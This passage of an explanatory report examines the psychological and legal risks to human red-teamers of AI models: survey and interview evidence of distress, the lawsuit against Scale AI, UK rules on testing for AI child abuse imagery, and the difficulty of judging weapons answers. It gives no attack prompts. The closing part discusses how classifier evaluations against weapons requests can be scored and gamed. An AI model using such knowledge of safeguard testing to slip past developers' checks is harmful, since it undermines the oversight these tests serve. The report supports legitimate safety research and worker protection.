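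According to the paper, attackers enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. This is based on surveys and informal feedback, for which the paper gives no figures. It gives figures only for the reviewers, who rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). "Upset" averaged 0.31, and the other four negative feelings averaged between 0.16 and 0.24. "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73. One reviewer wrote that the tasks were "so fun".

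These results are reassuring about this group, but they support few conclusions beyond it. The researchers sent out the optional survey irregularly and received 49 anonymous responses from a pool of 15 people. The average of 0.31 means a total of about 15 points, which could come from 15 responses indicating slight upset, or from three at the maximum, one just below it and 45 at zero. Because the responses were anonymous, nobody can tell from the published data whether any one person got worse over time. Workers were also free to leave, and those who found the job distressing were presumably the least likely to stay and fill in a survey about it.

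Most attackers did not do the work for long, either. The most active workers averaged about 600 attempts, which at ten or more conversations an hour would take at most about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. The study therefore can't show how a year of this work affects someone. Its models also produced only text and were much less capable than today's.

Letting labellers choose their topics protects them, but it may also affect which attacks they write. Reviewers labelled a sample of the attacks by topic, and child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common labels, perhaps partly because many people would avoid these subjects. A developer who needs examples of them has to assign the topic, as DeepMind assigned rules to Sparrow's attackers, and labellers then lose the protection of choosing. Asking for volunteers for each difficult topic would preserve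 some of that protection.

### Reports of distress

Other red-teamers describe a worse experience. Pendse and colleagues quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". They also draw on interviews by Zhang and others (a different team from the one that studied emergent misalignment), in which people reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest beliefs. Interviewees felt worse about themselves the better they were at red-teaming. One content worker described the job as "scarring their brain for money".

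Interviews can show that some people suffer in this way, but not how many, so they don't contradict Ganguli and colleagues' results. A task that most people enjoy for a few dozen hours could still injure a minority, or injure people who do it for much longer. In December 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* noted that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects.

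Pendse and colleagues fill part of the gap with evidence from other kinds of work. On reading harmful text, they draw on a survey of 188 content moderators, in which those who more often saw distressing content reported more distress. On producing it, they cite studies of US veterans in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. This suggests that taking part in violence does harm beyond that of witnessing it.

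A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is closer to typing to a chatbot than killing a person is. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner when she answered questions wrongly. Their bodies showed stress even though they knew she wasn't real. They also showed stress when she communicated only by text, but less than when they could see and hear her.

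The experiment makes it plausible that simulated harm affects people who know it is simulated. But it measured stress during a short session, not lasting injury, and the learner played a victim, whereas a chatbot that produces hate speech on request doesn't plead with the labeller to stop. It is still unknown whether imagining harm adds to the damage of reading about it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning willing workers either to attack a model or to read transcripts of other people's attacks, then comparing the two groups' sleep and mood over several months.

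Pendse and colleagues recommend protections drawn from professions with similar strains. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character, and red-teamers could similarly keep a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of each session. Managers could vary the assignments, as some social-work researchers recommend for caseworkers. This might also make the attacks less repetitive. Pendse and colleagues did not test these proposals on red-teamers.

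Confidentiality makes support harder to organise. Red-teamers often sign agreements not to disclose the weaknesses they find, which can make them reluctant to talk about their work at all. Pendse and colleagues point out that such agreements may not cover a worker's feelings, so people from different companies could still meet to discuss them. Many contractors also have no employer's health plan to pay for treatment, and advice about mindfulness is a poor substitute for it. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body, modelled on the US actors' union, that could help contractors get health insurance and negotiate time for debriefing.

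Developers could also reduce labellers' exposure to harmful text by having models do more of the attacking, but people would still have to read the outputs that automatic graders can't judge, which may include some of the worst.

### The lawsuit against Scale AI

On 17 January 2025, six former contractors for Scale AI, a company that provides training data to AI developers, sued it and two related firms, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem, in federal court in Northern California (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). They allege that the companies failed to tell them accurately how disturbing the content would be.

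According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, the contractors also say that the companies negligently failed to provide a safe workplace, and they want to represent thousands of others who did similar work. The material allegedly included images, videos and prompts about suicidal thoughts, sexual predation and child abuse. The contractors claim injuries including depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury, according to *Tasked with Troubling Content*, an article by the US law firm Epstein Becker Green.

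These are all allegations. The law firm's 2025 article describes the case, Schuster v. Scale AI, as still before the court, and none of the three accounts reports a ruling on whether the companies were negligent or the work caused the injuries. The case's current status is unclear.

A separate federal investigation of Scale AI ended without a public finding that settled the matter. Gazetteer SF reports that the US Department of Labor dropped it on 9 May 2025, the same day a former worker sued the company for alleged wage theft. Dropping the investigation doesn't show that the company did nothing wrong, and the lawsuit concerns pay, not harmful content.

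If the contractors' account is right, they did not get an accurate warning before the work started, which was the cheapest of the protections that Ganguli and colleagues used. A warning costs almost nothing to write, although it may deter some applicants.

### Images that testers may not create

Some outputs are illegal to produce, even though warnings and fair pay can make distressing work acceptable to the person doing it. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. In the UK, it is a crime to create or possess them, even if a model invented the child. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that this has applied in all contexts, including safety testing.

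A tester can therefore find out directly whether a model will refuse such a request only by making it. If the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, describes this risk of committing an offence by accident in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Choosing between existing images is no safer, because a labeller who picks the worse of two illegal images has to possess both. According to AISI, most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". They might, for example, test how a model handles related but lawful requests, which doesn't show how it would handle an unlawful one.

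On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced a legal change that would let ministers name AI developers and charities as authorised testers for AI child abuse images (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, wrote that the change also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. He said companies testing for any of this material were "legally blocked" or faced significant legal risk.

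Parliament passed the change as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the relevant sections came into force on 29 June 2026. That did not make testing legal straight away. The Act only gives a minister the power to create a defence, and several steps have to follow:

1. The minister drafts regulations that set out the defence.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve them.
3. The minister authorises particular testers and sets conditions for each.

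It is unclear whether the government has completed even the first step. Until it completes all three, a company that tests a model directly faces the same legal risk as before.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a planned system in which testers may have to pay fees to cover its costs, the minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and breaking the conditions may become a crime punishable by a fine. AISI expects only a few organisations to qualify. It is helping to design safeguards to stop images from leaking and to protect the researchers' well-being, so the law may require support that other red-teamers get only if their employer chooses to provide it.

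The new defence may not cover everything adversarial collection involves. The memorandum defines testing as investigating whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or can be used to create it. It doesn't mention training a classifier or reward model on the results. A developer might therefore be allowed to discover a failure but not to keep the output as a training example. The memorandum also doesn't specify whether a company's authorisation would cover its outside contractors.

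The same Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised to make such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence is aimed at people who adapt models for this purpose, not at ordinary developers. Authorised testers could receive permission to possess such a model to study it.

Testing before release also can't stop offenders from adapting models afterwards, whatever the law permits. AISI points out that this will continue, especially with models offenders can download and run themselves. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners want the government to go further.

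These laws matter for language models as well as image generators. It is already an offence in the UK to possess written advice on sexually abusing children, and Hanson's letter mentions advice on grooming as something the new defence should let authorised people test for. A labeller who gets a chatbot to give such advice and saves the reply, as red-teamers normally do, may therefore be at legal risk even without an image.

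The rules also differ between countries. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts American and British law on these images. A developer with labellers in both countries can't assume that a test lawful in one is lawful in the other.

### Weapons content that ordinary labellers can't judge

The first difficulty with requests about weapons is knowing whether an attack has worked. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, and the researchers were themselves unsure how to judge the answers. The data may therefore include useless answers labelled as serious failures because they sounded confident, and dangerous answers labelled as harmless because they looked dull.

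Besides bringing in specialist organisations, they suggested letting workers flag attacks that needed an expert to assess. A few qualified people could then judge the flagged conversations, while the crowd judged the rest. This saves experts' time, but depends on workers recognising when they lack the knowledge to judge an attack. The alternative is to choose attackers for their expertise from the start, as Ganguli and colleagues say OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E 2.

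An expert without a security clearance can't check a model's answer against classified information, and one with a clearance may not be allowed to explain their verdict to the developer. Ganguli and colleagues did not use cleared experts and don't discuss how a developer should work with them. A cleared expert could in principle return only a grade, which would be enough to train a classifier, but the developer would not learn what the model had got right.

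In its later tests of classifiers for weapons requests, Anthropic avoided part of this problem by comparing the detail in each answer with that in an unprotected model's answer, so nobody had to know whether the instructions would work. But if the unprotected model was wrong, an attacker could get full marks by extracting the same mistakes. The comparison therefore measures how well the safeguards withhold what the model would otherwise say, but not how dangerous that information is.
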